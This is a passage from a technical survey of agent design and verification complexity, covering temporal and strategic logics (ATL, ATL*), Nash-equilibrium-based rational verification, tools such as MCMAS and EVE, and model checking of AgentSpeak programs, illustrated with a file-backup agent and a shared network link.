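Both procedures for the file agent are fast because the outcome of an action depends only on the current state. In general, τ takes the whole run as its input, and an environment where earlier events affect the outcome is called *history-dependent*. For example, a storage service might lock the account after the third failed copy, so that copying in *failed* has different outcomes at different times. An engineer can always encode the history in the state, here by replacing *failed* with *failed once*, *failed twice* and *locked*, but the number of states may become very large. An environment with three states and two actions has up to 6²⁰ possible sequences of twenty moves, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵.

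How hard it is to design an agent depends on whether an action's outcome depends on the history of the run, whether each action has a single outcome, and whether there is a limit b on the number of actions in a run. The results are the same for achievement and maintenance tasks, except in one respect when there is no limit.

| Outcome depends on | Deterministic? | Limit on actions | Design problem |
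|---|---|---|---|
| current state | yes | b | NL-complete |
| current state | no | b | P-complete |
| whole history | yes | b | NP-complete |
| whole history | no | b | PSPACE-complete |
| whole history | no | 2ᵇ | NEXPSPACE-complete |
| whole history | either | none | undecidable |

The problems in the first two rows are the easy ones. NL-complete problems are about as hard as finding a path through a graph, which takes very little memory, and P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. In the history-dependent rows, the input contains τ as a short, fast program instead of a table, so a small input can describe a very large game.

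If a history-dependent environment is deterministic, each agent has exactly one run, so a list of at most b actions is a complete plan. Anyone can check such a plan quickly by following it, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, as with other NP-complete problems. If the environment is non-deterministic, a plan has to cover every sequence of outcomes and may be exponentially large, but a search that explores one branch at a time still needs only polynomial memory. If runs may last 2ᵇ actions, even one branch can be exponentially long, and the problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

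Wooldridge established the PSPACE result for both kinds of task. Stewart then proved that it holds even for environments with three states and two actions. The three states in the proof are, in effect, "last went left", "last went right" and "goal". The history contains all other information about the position, and τ is defined to use that history to determine what a simulated computer is doing. The agent chooses left or right at some steps of the computation, and the environment chooses at others.

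With two states the problem drops to NP-complete. Only one of the states is not a goal, so the agent sees the same thing after every action until it succeeds, and it can do no better than follow a fixed list of actions. The number of states is therefore a poor measure of how hard an environment is to reason about. Stewart concludes that only other kinds of restriction could make the problem tractable. The most obvious is to restrict τ, but requiring τ to run in linear time is not enough.

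More complicated tasks need not be harder. For example, the file agent should normally reach *done* and also avoid *lost*. Laurence and colleagues report that in history-dependent environments, every such combination of reaching and avoiding that isn't trivially true or false is as hard as a plain achievement task. Stewart adds that if the number of actions is limited to b, any property in the standard temporal logics can be decided in PSPACE.

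### Why the unlimited case is undecidable

The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). For any program P, we can build an environment with two states, *running* and *halted*, and one action, *wait*. After n waits, τ simulates the first n steps of P and returns *halted* if P has stopped by then and *running* otherwise. The agent avoids *halted* for ever exactly when P never stops, so an algorithm for either the maintenance task or the task of reaching *halted* would solve the halting problem. Since there is only one action, there is only one agent, so the argument covers verification as well as design.

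The construction works only if history matters and runs have no length limit. If runs have at most b actions, there are finitely many of them and a computer can try them all, though this may be slow. If only the current state matters, the two procedures for the file agent still work when runs are infinite, because each pass adds or removes at least one state and there are finitely many states.

The two kinds of task differ in what a search can establish. If some agent reaches a goal state on every run, there must be a number of actions within which it always succeeds, because each action has finitely many outcomes. A program that tries the limits 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find such an agent if there is one, but may search forever if there isn't. For a maintenance task, if no agent can avoid the bad states, trying increasing limits will eventually show this. But if an agent can avoid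 them, no general method is sure to confirm it. This makes maintenance tasks more awkward for safety, where one wants to confirm that a task can be done safely.

### How hard verification is

Stewart points out that when there is only one action, design amounts to verification. The problem is then co-NP-complete if there are three or more states and a limit of b actions. This means that a failure is easy to demonstrate once found, but demonstrating success requires accounting for every run. For the hasty agent, a single run (start, copy, failed, delete, lost) demonstrates failure.

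*The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification* (Wooldridge and Dunne, 2001) studies verification for agents in general, a problem Stewart lists as PSPACE-complete. This classification is too pessimistic for many agents. If a computer can quickly work out the agent's next action and quickly tell whether a finished run counts as a success, then verification is in co-NP, because a single bad run of at most b actions is a short proof of failure, as in the one-action case. Verification can be harder than that only if the agent's choices or the specification are themselves hard to evaluate.

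So it is usually easier to check a given agent than to find out whether a good one exists, at least when the environment is non-deterministic. According to Wooldridge and colleagues, the physical world can be treated as non-deterministic for all practical purposes.

### Agents with limited memory

In all these results, the agent can remember everything that has happened. A program for such an agent may need a separate instruction for every possible run, so an agent that exists mathematically may be impossible to build. Laurence and colleagues therefore studied *reactive* agents, which choose their action from the current state alone, and *k-reactive* agents, which use the last k states and the actions between them.

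The careful and hasty agents are both reactive. With five states and two actions, five bits are enough to store any reactive file agent. But some tasks need more memory. Suppose at most two of three backup disks are broken, and the state *failed* doesn't record which disk the agent has just tried. An agent that tries each disk in turn is certain to get a good copy. A reactive agent picks one disk in *start* and one in *failed*, then keeps retrying the second, so it fails whenever those two are the broken ones. A 2-reactive agent succeeds because it can tell a failure straight after *start* from a failure after another failure.

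When the environment is non-deterministic and history-dependent, deciding whether a suitable reactive agent exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The question is whether some table of actions makes every run succeed, which involves one choice of table followed by one check over all runs. Designing an agent with full memory instead involves up to b alternating choices by the agent and the environment. The reactive version is therefore easier than PSPACE under the usual assumptions, but it has no known polynomial-time algorithm either. In deterministic environments, both versions are NP-complete. Allowing any fixed k changes neither the Σ₂ᵖ result nor the NP result.

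Laurence and colleagues also define *oblivious* agents, whose choices depend only on how many actions they have taken. The file agent whose copy command reports nothing is an example.

### The best program for a given machine

Computing time is limited as well as memory, so Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that AI had been using the wrong standard of rationality, *perfect rationality*. It requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, but working out that action takes time, and any non-trivial environment will have changed before the agent finishes. In practice, AI researchers had settled for *calculative rationality*, which means eventually returning the choice that was right when the agent started thinking. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. *Metalevel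 rationality* means choosing the best computation to perform before each action, but making that choice also takes time and is often harder than choosing the action itself.

Their alternative is to optimise over programs. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, Env) the expected utility of running program l on M in the environments the designer has in mind. Then:

- a perfectly rational agent has the agent function f with the highest V(f, Env), out of all agent functions;
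- a *bounded-optimal* agent has the program l in L with the highest V(l, M, Env).

Only the second definition refers to the machine, M. A perfectly rational function may be impossible for any program on M to produce in time, but at least one program on M must be the best. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold at most 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results at chess under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify it.

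They did find the best program in simpler cases. One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address and route the letter before the next one arrives. The designer has a set of decision procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q, the expected reward for acting on its answer. If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay reduces the reward by c, the best program is the procedure with the highest q − ct. If the deadline is unpredictable, it can be better to run several procedures in sequence, so that the machine has some answer ready whenever the deadline comes.

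With a fixed penalty per second, the bounded-optimal program for the file agent can be unsafe. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the agent can use one of two procedures. The first deletes the original as soon as the copy command reports success, which takes one second and has an expected reward of 9.9 before the penalty. The second compares the copy with the original before deleting it, which takes sixty seconds and raises the expected reward to 10. After the penalty, the procedures are worth 9.89 and 9.40, so the bounded-optimal program skips the comparison and will sometimes destroy a file that has no good copy.

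### A rational agent that breaks the rule

Limited computing time is not the real source of the trouble. When the designer gave a point for freed space and nothing for a surviving copy, even a perfectly rational agent deleted the file at once. The same can happen when the designer does prefer *done* to *lost*. Suppose the designer gives *done* a value of 10 and *lost* a value of 9, since the user mainly wants the space, and charges 1 for each attempt to copy. Deleting is free, and each copy fails with probability 0.1. The agents then score as follows:

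| Agent | Expected utility | Probability of *lost* |
|---|---|---|
| deletes at once | 9 | 1 |
| hasty: copies once, then deletes | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| careful: copies until it succeeds | about 8.89 | 0 |

The careful agent needs 1/0.9 attempts on average, or about 1.11, so its expected utility is 10 − 1.11 = 8.89. The hasty agent loses 1 and then gains 10 with probability 0.9 and 9 otherwise, so its expected utility is 8.9. The ranking by utility is therefore the exact reverse of the ranking by safety, and the rational agent deletes the file on its first move.

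As before, the result depends on the utilities and the failure rate. If *lost* is worth 8.8 instead of 9, the careful agent is the best of the three. If half of all copies also fail, it earns only 8, and deleting at once is best again. So a proof that the agent is rational also proves that it keeps the rule, but only if these numbers have certain values. Someone has to estimate the failure rate, and it can change after deployment.

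Rationality is also harder to establish, because showing that an agent is optimal requires comparing it with every other agent, or with every other program that fits on the machine. Showing that it never enters *lost* requires examining only its own runs.

A designer who wants both can treat the rule as a constraint, discarding every agent that has a run through *lost* and choosing the one with the highest expected utility from the rest. In this example only the careful agent remains, and the rule lowers expected utility by about 0.11 points per file. On a real machine, the rule may exclude every agent. If the disk can silently corrupt a copy and the agent has to free the space within thirty seconds, no program has time for the sixty-second comparison, and the designer has to relax the deadline or buy faster hardware.

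## Strategies and equilibria among several agents (1997 to 2026)

The agent design problem treats the environment as an opponent, because a guarantee has to cover the worst outcome. When the environment contains other agents, the worst outcome may be one that none of them has a reason to cause. Since 1997 researchers have developed two ways to reason about such systems. Alternating-time temporal logic describes what a group of agents can force whatever the others do, and rational verification determines what happens when every agent pursues its own goal.

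Suppose agents a and b share a network link. In each time slot, each agent either sends or stays silent, and both choose at the same moment:

| | b silent | b sends |
|---|---|---|
| **a silent** | idle | b alone |
| **a sends** | a alone | collision |

Each agent's goal is to have the link to itself infinitely often, which is □◇(a alone) for a and □◇(b alone) for b.

### What a group can force

In branching-time logic, EF(a alone) is true of this link because some combination of choices by *both* agents lets a send alone. The formula does not show whether a can do so without the other agent's help. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1997; full version 2002) replaced "on some future" and "on every future" with an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ for each group of agents A. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in A can act so that φ holds, whatever the other agents do.

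Formulas of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describe a *concurrent game structure*. The structure has a set of agents, a set of states, the facts true in each state, a set of moves for each agent in each state, and a function that gives the next state for every combination of moves. A strategy maps each finite sequence of states to a move. For a set of agents A, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a state if there are strategies, one for each agent in A, such that φ holds on every run from that state in which the members of A follow them.

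For the shared link:

- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□¬collision is true, because a can stay silent.
- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇(a alone) is false, because b can send in every slot.
- ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩◇(a alone) is true, because b can agree to be silent.

The operator means "on some future" if the group contains every agent and "on every future" if the group is empty, so the older branching-time operators are two special cases. The design problem for the file-deletion agent is a third special case. With the disk as the second player, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩□¬lost is true exactly when a suitable agent exists.

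The algorithm checks ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□p by removing states, as in the design problem, but considers joint moves of A instead of one agent's actions. It takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, and the problem is P-complete. However, the number of transitions grows quickly with the number of agents. A link with ten agents has 2¹⁰ combinations of moves in every state.

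### From ATL to ATL*

ATL allows only one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, so it cannot express the agents' goals on the link, which need "always" and "eventually" together. The nested formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇(a alone) doesn't express a's goal either. If a has the link to itself but only enough battery charge for one transmission, the formula is true, because a can keep the ability to send forever by never sending, but a cannot send infinitely often.

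The extended logic ATL* removes the restriction. It allows the formula ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩(□◇(a alone) ∧ □◇(b alone)), which is true because the agents can take turns. However, model checking becomes 2EXPTIME-complete if agents can remember the whole history. *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, by Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, describes an algorithm whose running time grows as the size of the model raised to a power that is exponential in the length of the formula. Adding a few symbols to the formula can therefore square the running time.

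Part of this cost comes from memory. Consider an agent at a junction that has to visit both the left room and the right room, each of which leads back to the junction. An agent without memory makes the same choice every time and only ever sees one room. ATL formulas never need memory when agents can see the whole state, but ATL* formulas can. The complexity of model checking, measured in transitions and formula length, is:

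| Agents see | Agents remember | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole state | nothing | P | PSPACE |
| the whole state | everything | P | 2EXPTIME |
| part of the state | nothing | Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| part of the state | everything | undecidable | undecidable |

Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it had a subroutine for NP problems.

### When agents see only part of the state

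An agent with a partial view must make the same move in any two situations that look the same to it, so it has fewer strategies. Bulling and colleagues give an example in which two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. If exactly one robot pushes, the carriage moves one step in the direction that robot pushes. If both push or both wait, the carriage doesn't move.

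Starting from position 0, robot 1 alone can keep the carriage out of position 1 for ever by waiting whenever the carriage is at 0 and pushing whenever it is at 2. If positions 0 and 2 look identical to robot 1, it can no longer follow this strategy, which needs a different move in each, and no other strategy works. Memory can make up for some of the missing information. The two robots can together bring the carriage to a chosen position and keep it there if they have memory, but not otherwise. One pushes for three steps while the other waits, and by then both have worked out where the carriage is.

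The algorithm for ATL stops working when agents have partial views, because it builds a strategy one state at a time, and a choice in one state now fixes the choice in every state that looks the same to the agent. A checker can still try every strategy if the agents have no memory, since there are finitely many, but with unlimited memory there are infinitely many. Alur and colleagues reported that the problem with unlimited memory was undecidable, citing unpublished work, and *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proved it using game structures that simulate Turing machines.

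Limiting memory restores decidability only if the limit is fixed in advance. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) shows that with a fixed bound, the problem has the same complexity as with no memory. If agents may use any finite amount of memory, the problem is undecidable for three or more agents.

### MCMAS

MCMAS (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) is the best-known tool for checking such properties. Its models are interpreted systems, in which each agent has a local state, and its formulas combine ATL with operators for knowledge. It represents sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact form of Boolean formula.

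One experiment with the model checker MCMAS uses an old Chinese story in which the general Tian Ji races horses against the king. Each has a fast, a medium and a slow horse, and the king's horse is faster in each class. Tian Ji knows that the king will run his horses from fastest to slowest. MCMAS finds that ⟨⟨TianJi⟩⟩◇win is true, meaning that Tian Ji has a strategy that ensures he eventually wins. It also prints the strategy, which is to race his slow horse against the king's fastest and then win the other two races. In a version with 40 horses and 197 Boolean variables, this took 224 seconds with the first of four variable orderings. The third ordering was the fastest for 35 horses, but with 40 the check had not finished after 24 hours.

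The result depends on the king's behaviour, which is fixed in the model. If the king could choose any order, he could match each of Tian Ji's horses with his own of the same class and win every race, so the formula would be false.

In MCMAS, agents have partial views and remember past states only if the modeller records them in the local state. By default, an agent can also act differently in two global states that it cannot distinguish, which Lomuscio and colleagues describe as a kind of guessing. To check what an agent can really enforce, the user has to switch on an option that forbids this.

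The number of agents is a harder limit. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), MCMAS could not build a model of 90 robots within an hour. For that scenario, an extended version of MCMAS checked a property for two robots in under 0.1 seconds and established that it also holds for any larger number.

### In some equilibrium, or in every one

ATL allows for every possible behaviour of the other agents, including behaviour that defeats their own purposes. Rational verification examines only the runs that could arise if every agent pursued its goal sensibly. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent i a goal γᵢ, a formula about a single run. The agents' strategies are deterministic finite-state machines, so choosing one for each agent fixes a single run. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium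 if no agent whose goal fails on that run could achieve it by changing only its own strategy.

For a game and a formula φ there are then two questions:

- **E-Nash:** does φ hold on the run of *some* Nash equilibrium?
- **A-Nash:** does φ hold on the run of *every* Nash equilibrium?

Both are 2EXPTIME-complete. For a designer, E-Nash asks whether good behaviour could be stable, and A-Nash asks whether stable behaviour must be good.

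On the shared link, let φ be □¬collision. Suppose a sends in odd slots and b in even slots. Both achieve their goals, so neither can gain by changing its strategy. This equilibrium has no collisions, so the answer to E-Nash is yes. Now suppose both agents send in every slot. Neither ever sends alone, and neither can change that by changing its own strategy, because the other still sends in every slot. This is also an equilibrium, but every slot has a collision, so the answer to A-Nash is no.

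In one stranger equilibrium, each agent stays silent until the other sends, and from then on sends in every slot. Neither agent ever sends, so the run has no collisions, but the link is useless. This is an equilibrium because if a sends first, it has the link to itself once and never again, which doesn't achieve its goal.

The same threat can support any repeating pattern of sending and silence. The agents follow the pattern, and if one departs from it, the other sends forever. An agent gains nothing by departing, whether or not it was already achieving its goal. A formula therefore holds in every equilibrium of this game only if it holds on every run, so assuming that the agents are rational gives the designer no further guarantees.

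The threats work only if agents can observe each other. If neither agent could detect what the other was doing, permanent collision would still be an equilibrium, but permanent silence would not, because either agent could start sending without provoking a response.

A-Nash can also mislead, because the answer is yes for every formula if a game has no equilibrium. Suppose agents a and b each pick one of two channels, once. Agent a wants to be on the same channel as b, and b wants to be on a different one. Whatever they pick, one of them would rather have picked the other channel, so the game has no equilibrium. "They meet" and "they do not meet" then both hold in every equilibrium. An engineer who gets a yes to A-Nash should also check that an equilibrium exists.

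### Tools for finding equilibria

Gutierrez and colleagues built a tool, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), that answers all three questions. It tries each possible set of winners, the agents whose goals are met. For each loser, it computes the states from which all the other agents could together block that loser's goal. It then looks for a run on which every winner's goal is met and no loser can leave its set of blocking states by changing its move. On the link, any agent's goal can be blocked from every state, so the condition on losers rules out no runs.

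One test of EVE models servers that hold copies of the same data. Each server either answers clients or exchanges updates with other servers (gossiping), and its goal is to gossip infinitely often. EVE confirmed that the servers do not all gossip for ever in any equilibrium, and that at least one server answers clients infinitely often in every equilibrium. These checks took 634 and 336 seconds with six servers (64 states and 729 transitions), and both exceeded the two-hour limit with seven. Two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, handled at most four servers on the same questions.

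These examples measure speed, as Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge, and give little evidence of the value of assuming rationality. Servers that gossip together must return to their clients at the next step, so both properties hold on every run of the protocol, whether or not the servers pursue goals.

In a second example, which makes more use of the agents' goals, two robots on a grid with obstacles each have to reach the opposite corner, and both must move at every step. In one 4 × 4 layout, no equilibrium lets both arrive without crashing, because one robot has nowhere to wait while the other passes. In another layout, each robot can move back and forth between two safe squares until the way is clear. On 7 × 7 grids with 21 obstacles, which had 228 states on average, EVE took about 49 seconds to decide whether a safe equilibrium existed.

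The three tools can also give different results on whether a game has an equilibrium. For one three-agent game with five states, EVE found an equilibrium and the other two found none. Strategies in EVE can depend on the moves that agents made, while strategies in the other two depend only on the resulting states. If two different moves lead to the same state, only agents in EVE can tell who deviated and punish that agent.

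PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, handles games with probabilities, which EVE does not. Its users can check whether a group of agents can ensure an outcome with at least a given probability. If the two agents on the shared link each toss a fair coin in every slot to decide whether to send, each has the link to itself in a quarter of the slots on average. Both then achieve their goals with probability 1 without agreeing on an order, but they also collide in a quarter of the slots on average.

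### Other notions of rationality

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that an agent would have no reason to carry out. *Subgame-perfect* equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, call it a better model of rational behaviour in these games, but study Nash equilibria first because they are easier to handle. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) covers both.

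On the shared link, every repeating pattern is still possible under subgame perfection. The agents can follow any such pattern and, if either departs from it, both send forever. This threat is credible because permanent collision is an equilibrium from any point onwards.

The other approach that Bruyère and colleagues study treats the agents as one party with several goals. A run is *Pareto-optimal* if no other run is at least as good for every goal and better for one. Since the agents on the link can both succeed, a run is Pareto-optimal only if both do. This excludes permanent collision and permanent silence. It doesn't guarantee □¬collision, because neither goal requires the agents to avoid every collision. They could collide in every third slot, take turns in the rest, and both still succeed.

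E-Nash and A-Nash have doubly exponential complexity largely because the goals are written in temporal logic, and both problems are easier with simpler goals. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) proves that E-Nash is PSPACE-complete when each agent wants the highest long-run average reward, even if φ is a temporal formula. Bruyère and colleagues consider agents that want to reach a target at the lowest cost while one further player, the system, follows a strategy announced in advance. Checking that every Nash equilibrium among the agents satisfies the system's requirement is then coNP-complete.

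### Choosing rules that make good behaviour rational

Rational synthesis is the problem of finding a strategy for the system that meets a requirement when the other agents respond rationally. In the cooperative version, the requirement must hold for at least one rational response, and in the non-cooperative version for all of them.

Suppose a switch controls the shared link. It assigns odd slots to a and even slots to b, and permanently disconnects any agent that sends out of turn. An agent that sends in all its own slots and no others is now certain to achieve its goal, because the other agent can disturb it only once before being disconnected. Both agents therefore succeed in any equilibrium, since an agent that failed could gain by changing to this strategy. An agent that succeeds has never sent out of turn, and every collision involves an agent that has, so no equilibrium contains a collision.

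This time, assuming rationality changes the result. A careless agent can still cause a collision, so □¬collision is false on some runs, but it is true in every equilibrium. Equilibria exist, for example when both agents keep to their slots.

Finding such rules automatically is much harder than checking them. For agents that minimise the cost of reaching a target, Bruyère and colleagues show that cooperative synthesis under Nash equilibrium is NP-complete. Non-cooperative synthesis is also NP-complete if only one agent responds to the system. With two or more, the problem is EXPTIME-hard, and they leave open whether any algorithm can solve it.

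### Are the goals known, and do agents play equilibria?

The proof about the switch relies on both agents wanting to send alone infinitely often. Suppose instead that a wants only to block b's first message. It is then rational for a to send in b's first slot and cause a collision, since a has achieved its goal by the time it is disconnected. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to an agent with this goal.

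Bruyère and colleagues defend the use of goals on the grounds that a detailed model of how a person or a sophisticated robot behaves is often too complex to build, while identifying what they are trying to do is often more feasible. This argument is reasonable for a delivery robot with one assigned destination but weaker for an agent whose designers cannot say what it is pursuing. An error in the goal can also reverse the result, as it does here.

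Agents may fail to reach an equilibrium even if the goals are right. Before the switch was installed, the link had two turn-taking equilibria, one in which a takes the odd slots and one in which b does. If each agent expects the equilibrium that favours it, both send and collide in every odd slot, and neither sends in any even slot. Each agent's strategy belongs to a collision-free equilibrium, but the combination is not an equilibrium, so A-Nash doesn't cover it.

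Gutierrez and colleagues regard Nash equilibrium as a natural starting point, without claiming that it is the only relevant notion, and say that a similar method may work for its refinements. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) instead assumes that every agent is rational, knows that the others are, knows that they know it, and so on. This assumption does not by itself require the agents to have settled on the same equilibrium.

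Good rules can also reduce the need for the assumption. With the switch in place, each agent has a strategy that achieves its goal whatever the other does, so neither has to predict the other. Whatever the agents' goals are, at most one collision can occur, because the first always leaves an agent disconnected. This bound is an ordinary safety property, and it holds even against the agent whose goal is to block b's message.

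Watching the agents can show whether they are behaving as the theory predicts, but the E-Nash and A-Nash questions need care here too. In *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (2023), a principal sees only some of the choices the agents made in a one-off game. It asks whether its goal holds in some, or in every, equilibrium consistent with what it saw. In one example, no equilibrium fits the observation, so the answer for "every equilibrium" is yes. The principal therefore gets the most reassuring answer when the evidence shows that the agents are not playing an equilibrium.

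### Learning and language-model agents

Recent work connects these logics to language models mainly by using the models to help with verification. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses them to turn plain-language requirements into ATL and ATL* formulas. This is useful because slightly different readings of a requirement can give different verdicts. For example, "Agent a can get the link to itself" could mean ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇(a alone), which is false, or ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩◇(a alone), which is true. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), a language model guides the search for simple, readable strategies, and a sound model checker verifies them, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

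Model checkers have also improved. *ATL*AS* (2025) presents a symbolic model checker for ATL* and tests it on a cybersecurity scenario. The logic previously had no dedicated tool for infinite runs. Such a checker still needs a finite model of the agents.

Groups of language-model agents are harder to verify. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that these agents usually cannot observe each other's internal reasoning. ATL can be checked efficiently when agents see the whole state, but language-model agents usually do not. When agents have partial views and perfect recall, checking ATL is undecidable. Bounded memory may be a more accurate assumption, since a language model reads a context of limited length, but there are far too many possible contexts for a checker to enumerate. The survey covers two studies that verify multi-agent systems, and both reduce the system to a single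 thread instead of modelling agents that act at the same time. Applied to the shared link, this reduction would remove collisions from the model.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses software to check each message between the agents against fixed rules as they negotiate. It does this instead of proving properties of all possible runs, so that the method is fast enough for live negotiations. The checks require no assumptions about what the agents want or whether they are in equilibrium, but they cover only the negotiations that take place.

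## Model checking of agent programs (2003 to 2026)

Checking what a program believes or intends first requires deciding which parts of it count as beliefs and intentions. An agent programming language fixes this choice for every program written in it. The programmer writes beliefs, goals and plans, and the interpreter keeps each kind in its own data structure, where a model checker can read it.

### Plans and the reasoning cycle

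Rao introduced AgentSpeak, one of the most studied of these languages, in 1996. It is a simplified form of the Procedural Reasoning System, a 1987 architecture in which agents choose among plans a programmer has prepared. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* that plans are prepared in advance because an agent with a tight deadline may not have time for the computation needed to work one out from scratch.

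An AgentSpeak plan has the form *trigger : context <- body*. The trigger is an event, such as gaining a belief or adopting a goal. The context is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body lists actions to perform, further goals to adopt and beliefs to add or remove. Gwendolen, a similar language, has the same three parts but calls the context a guard.

The careful file-deletion agent needs two plans:

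```
+!done : copied      <- delete.
+!done : not copied  <- copy; !done.
```

The trigger `+!done` means that the agent has just adopted the goal *done*, and `!done` in a body adopts that goal again. The belief `copied` means that a good copy exists. The hasty agent needs only one plan:

```
+!done : true <- copy; delete.
```

In each cycle, the interpreter reads messages and sensors, updates the agent's beliefs, and picks one event to handle. A plan is *relevant* if its trigger matches the event, and a relevant plan is *applicable* if its context follows from the agent's beliefs. The interpreter picks an applicable plan and puts its body on a stack called an intention. Then it executes one step of one intention.

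When the careful agent adopts *done*, both its plans are relevant but only the copying plan is applicable. If the copy fails, the agent still lacks the belief `copied` when it readopts the goal, so it copies again. Once a copy succeeds, the sensors supply the belief and the deletion plan becomes applicable. The code shows the agent's commitment strategy, which is blind commitment because the copying plan always readopts the goal. The programmer would have to write another plan to make the agent give up after three failures.

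### Translating AgentSpeak for existing checkers

The first work on model checking AgentSpeak programs, published in 2003, translated them into Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) describes this translation and a second one into Java, for the model checker Java PathFinder (JPF).

Spin needs a finite model, so the user sets limits on the number of beliefs, pending events, intentions and messages. If an agent exceeds a limit, verification stops with an error, so a limit that is too low cannot produce a false proof. The user also writes the environment by hand. Spin then explores every order in which the agents might carry out the parts of their cycles, so the check covers agents that run at different speeds.

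The test case has two robots on a 5 × 5 grid. Robot 1 searches for garbage and carries each piece to robot 2, which burns it. One or two pieces lie in random places, and robot 1's arm may fail to grip a piece up to twice. The checker found an error in an early version. The plan for collecting garbage had an empty context, so robot 1 behaved inconsistently when it passed a second piece while delivering the first.

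It also refuted a specification that had looked correct: whenever robot 1 believes there is garbage at its own position, there will eventually be garbage at robot 2's position. Robot 1 can drop the last piece beside robot 2, which burns it before robot 1 next updates its beliefs, so robot 1 briefly believes in garbage that no longer exists. The file agent's belief that a copy exists can be out of date in the same way.

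### AIL and AJPF

Each new agent language needed its own translation, which was slow to write and easy to get wrong. In *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues replaced these translations with a shared toolkit, the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a set of Java classes for building interpreters, with ready-made beliefs, goals, intentions and reasoning rules. Their interpreter for GOAL took about two weeks to build. Agent JPF (AJPF), an extended version of Java PathFinder, runs the interpreter with the agent's program inside it. It backtracks to every point where execution could have gone differently and checks the specification as it goes.

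Specifications are temporal formulas with five extra operators:

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | f follows from the beliefs of agent ag, by the inference procedure of its language |
| G(ag, f) | f is one of ag's goals |
| I(ag, f) | f is one of ag's goals and ag has selected a plan for it |
| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and ag performed it |
| P(f) | f is true in the environment and can be perceived |

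These definitions meet Wooldridge's demand for computational grounding, since the program's state determines whether each formula is true. They also remove several problems of the older logics. An agent believes only what its own inference procedure can derive, so it is not logically omniscient. It can intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain, because pain is not on its list of goals. An inspector can also read an intention from the present state, which was impossible under Cohen and Levesque's definition. However, the language is less expressive and cannot describe one agent's beliefs about another's.

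For an agent f that handles one file, the rule "no deletion before a successful copy" becomes

((¬A(f, delete)) U B(f, copied)) ∨ □¬A(f, delete)

The simpler formula □(A(f, delete) → B(f, copied)) can give a false alarm, because A refers to the *last* action. If the backup disk breaks after a correct deletion, the agent stops believing `copied` while the deletion is still its last action, and the formula becomes false.

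Neither formula requires the belief to be true. A program that adds `copied` after every attempt satisfies both and still loses files. The designer can check the belief separately with □(B(f, copied) → P(copied)), but P refers to the environment model, which is another Java program that someone has to write.

### Fewer states, slower checks

JPF alone can check an agent interpreter, but it stores many states that matter only to the Java code. AJPF therefore stores a state only when an agent has finished a reasoning cycle. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (2008), measured the effect on a single agent that picks up an object. To check that the agent eventually does so, JPF needed about seven minutes and 11,080 states, while AJPF needed four seconds and 11 states. However, AJPF cannot detect a belief that appears and disappears within one cycle,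 so users must avoid specifications that depend on such changes.

Dennis and colleagues then tried larger systems. In their *contract net*, a manager asks other agents in turn to take on a goal and accepts the first offer. The property to check was that the manager eventually believes all its goals have been achieved. In their auctions, the highest bidder should eventually believe that it has won. More elaborate versions let bidders pool their money. If three agents bid 100, 150 and 200 separately, the third should win, but the first two can form a coalition and win with 250. In the most complicated version, an agent whose coalition loses stops trusting its partner and looks for another.

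In the published code for the simplest auction with four agents, the auctioneer's only plan for choosing a winner awards the item to whoever bid 200. A proof about this program shows that the messages arrive and the right agent learns the result, but it doesn't show that the auctioneer can compare bids, as the property suggests it can. The auctioneers in some later versions do compare bids.

In both scenarios, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents. One reason is that events can happen in many orders. Two agents that each run five cycles can take turns in 252 different orders, and three agents in 756,756. Many of these orders lead to the same state, and the checker backtracks when it recognises a state it has already explored. This works only if the programmer hides counters and similar bookkeeping, which would otherwise make identical states look different.

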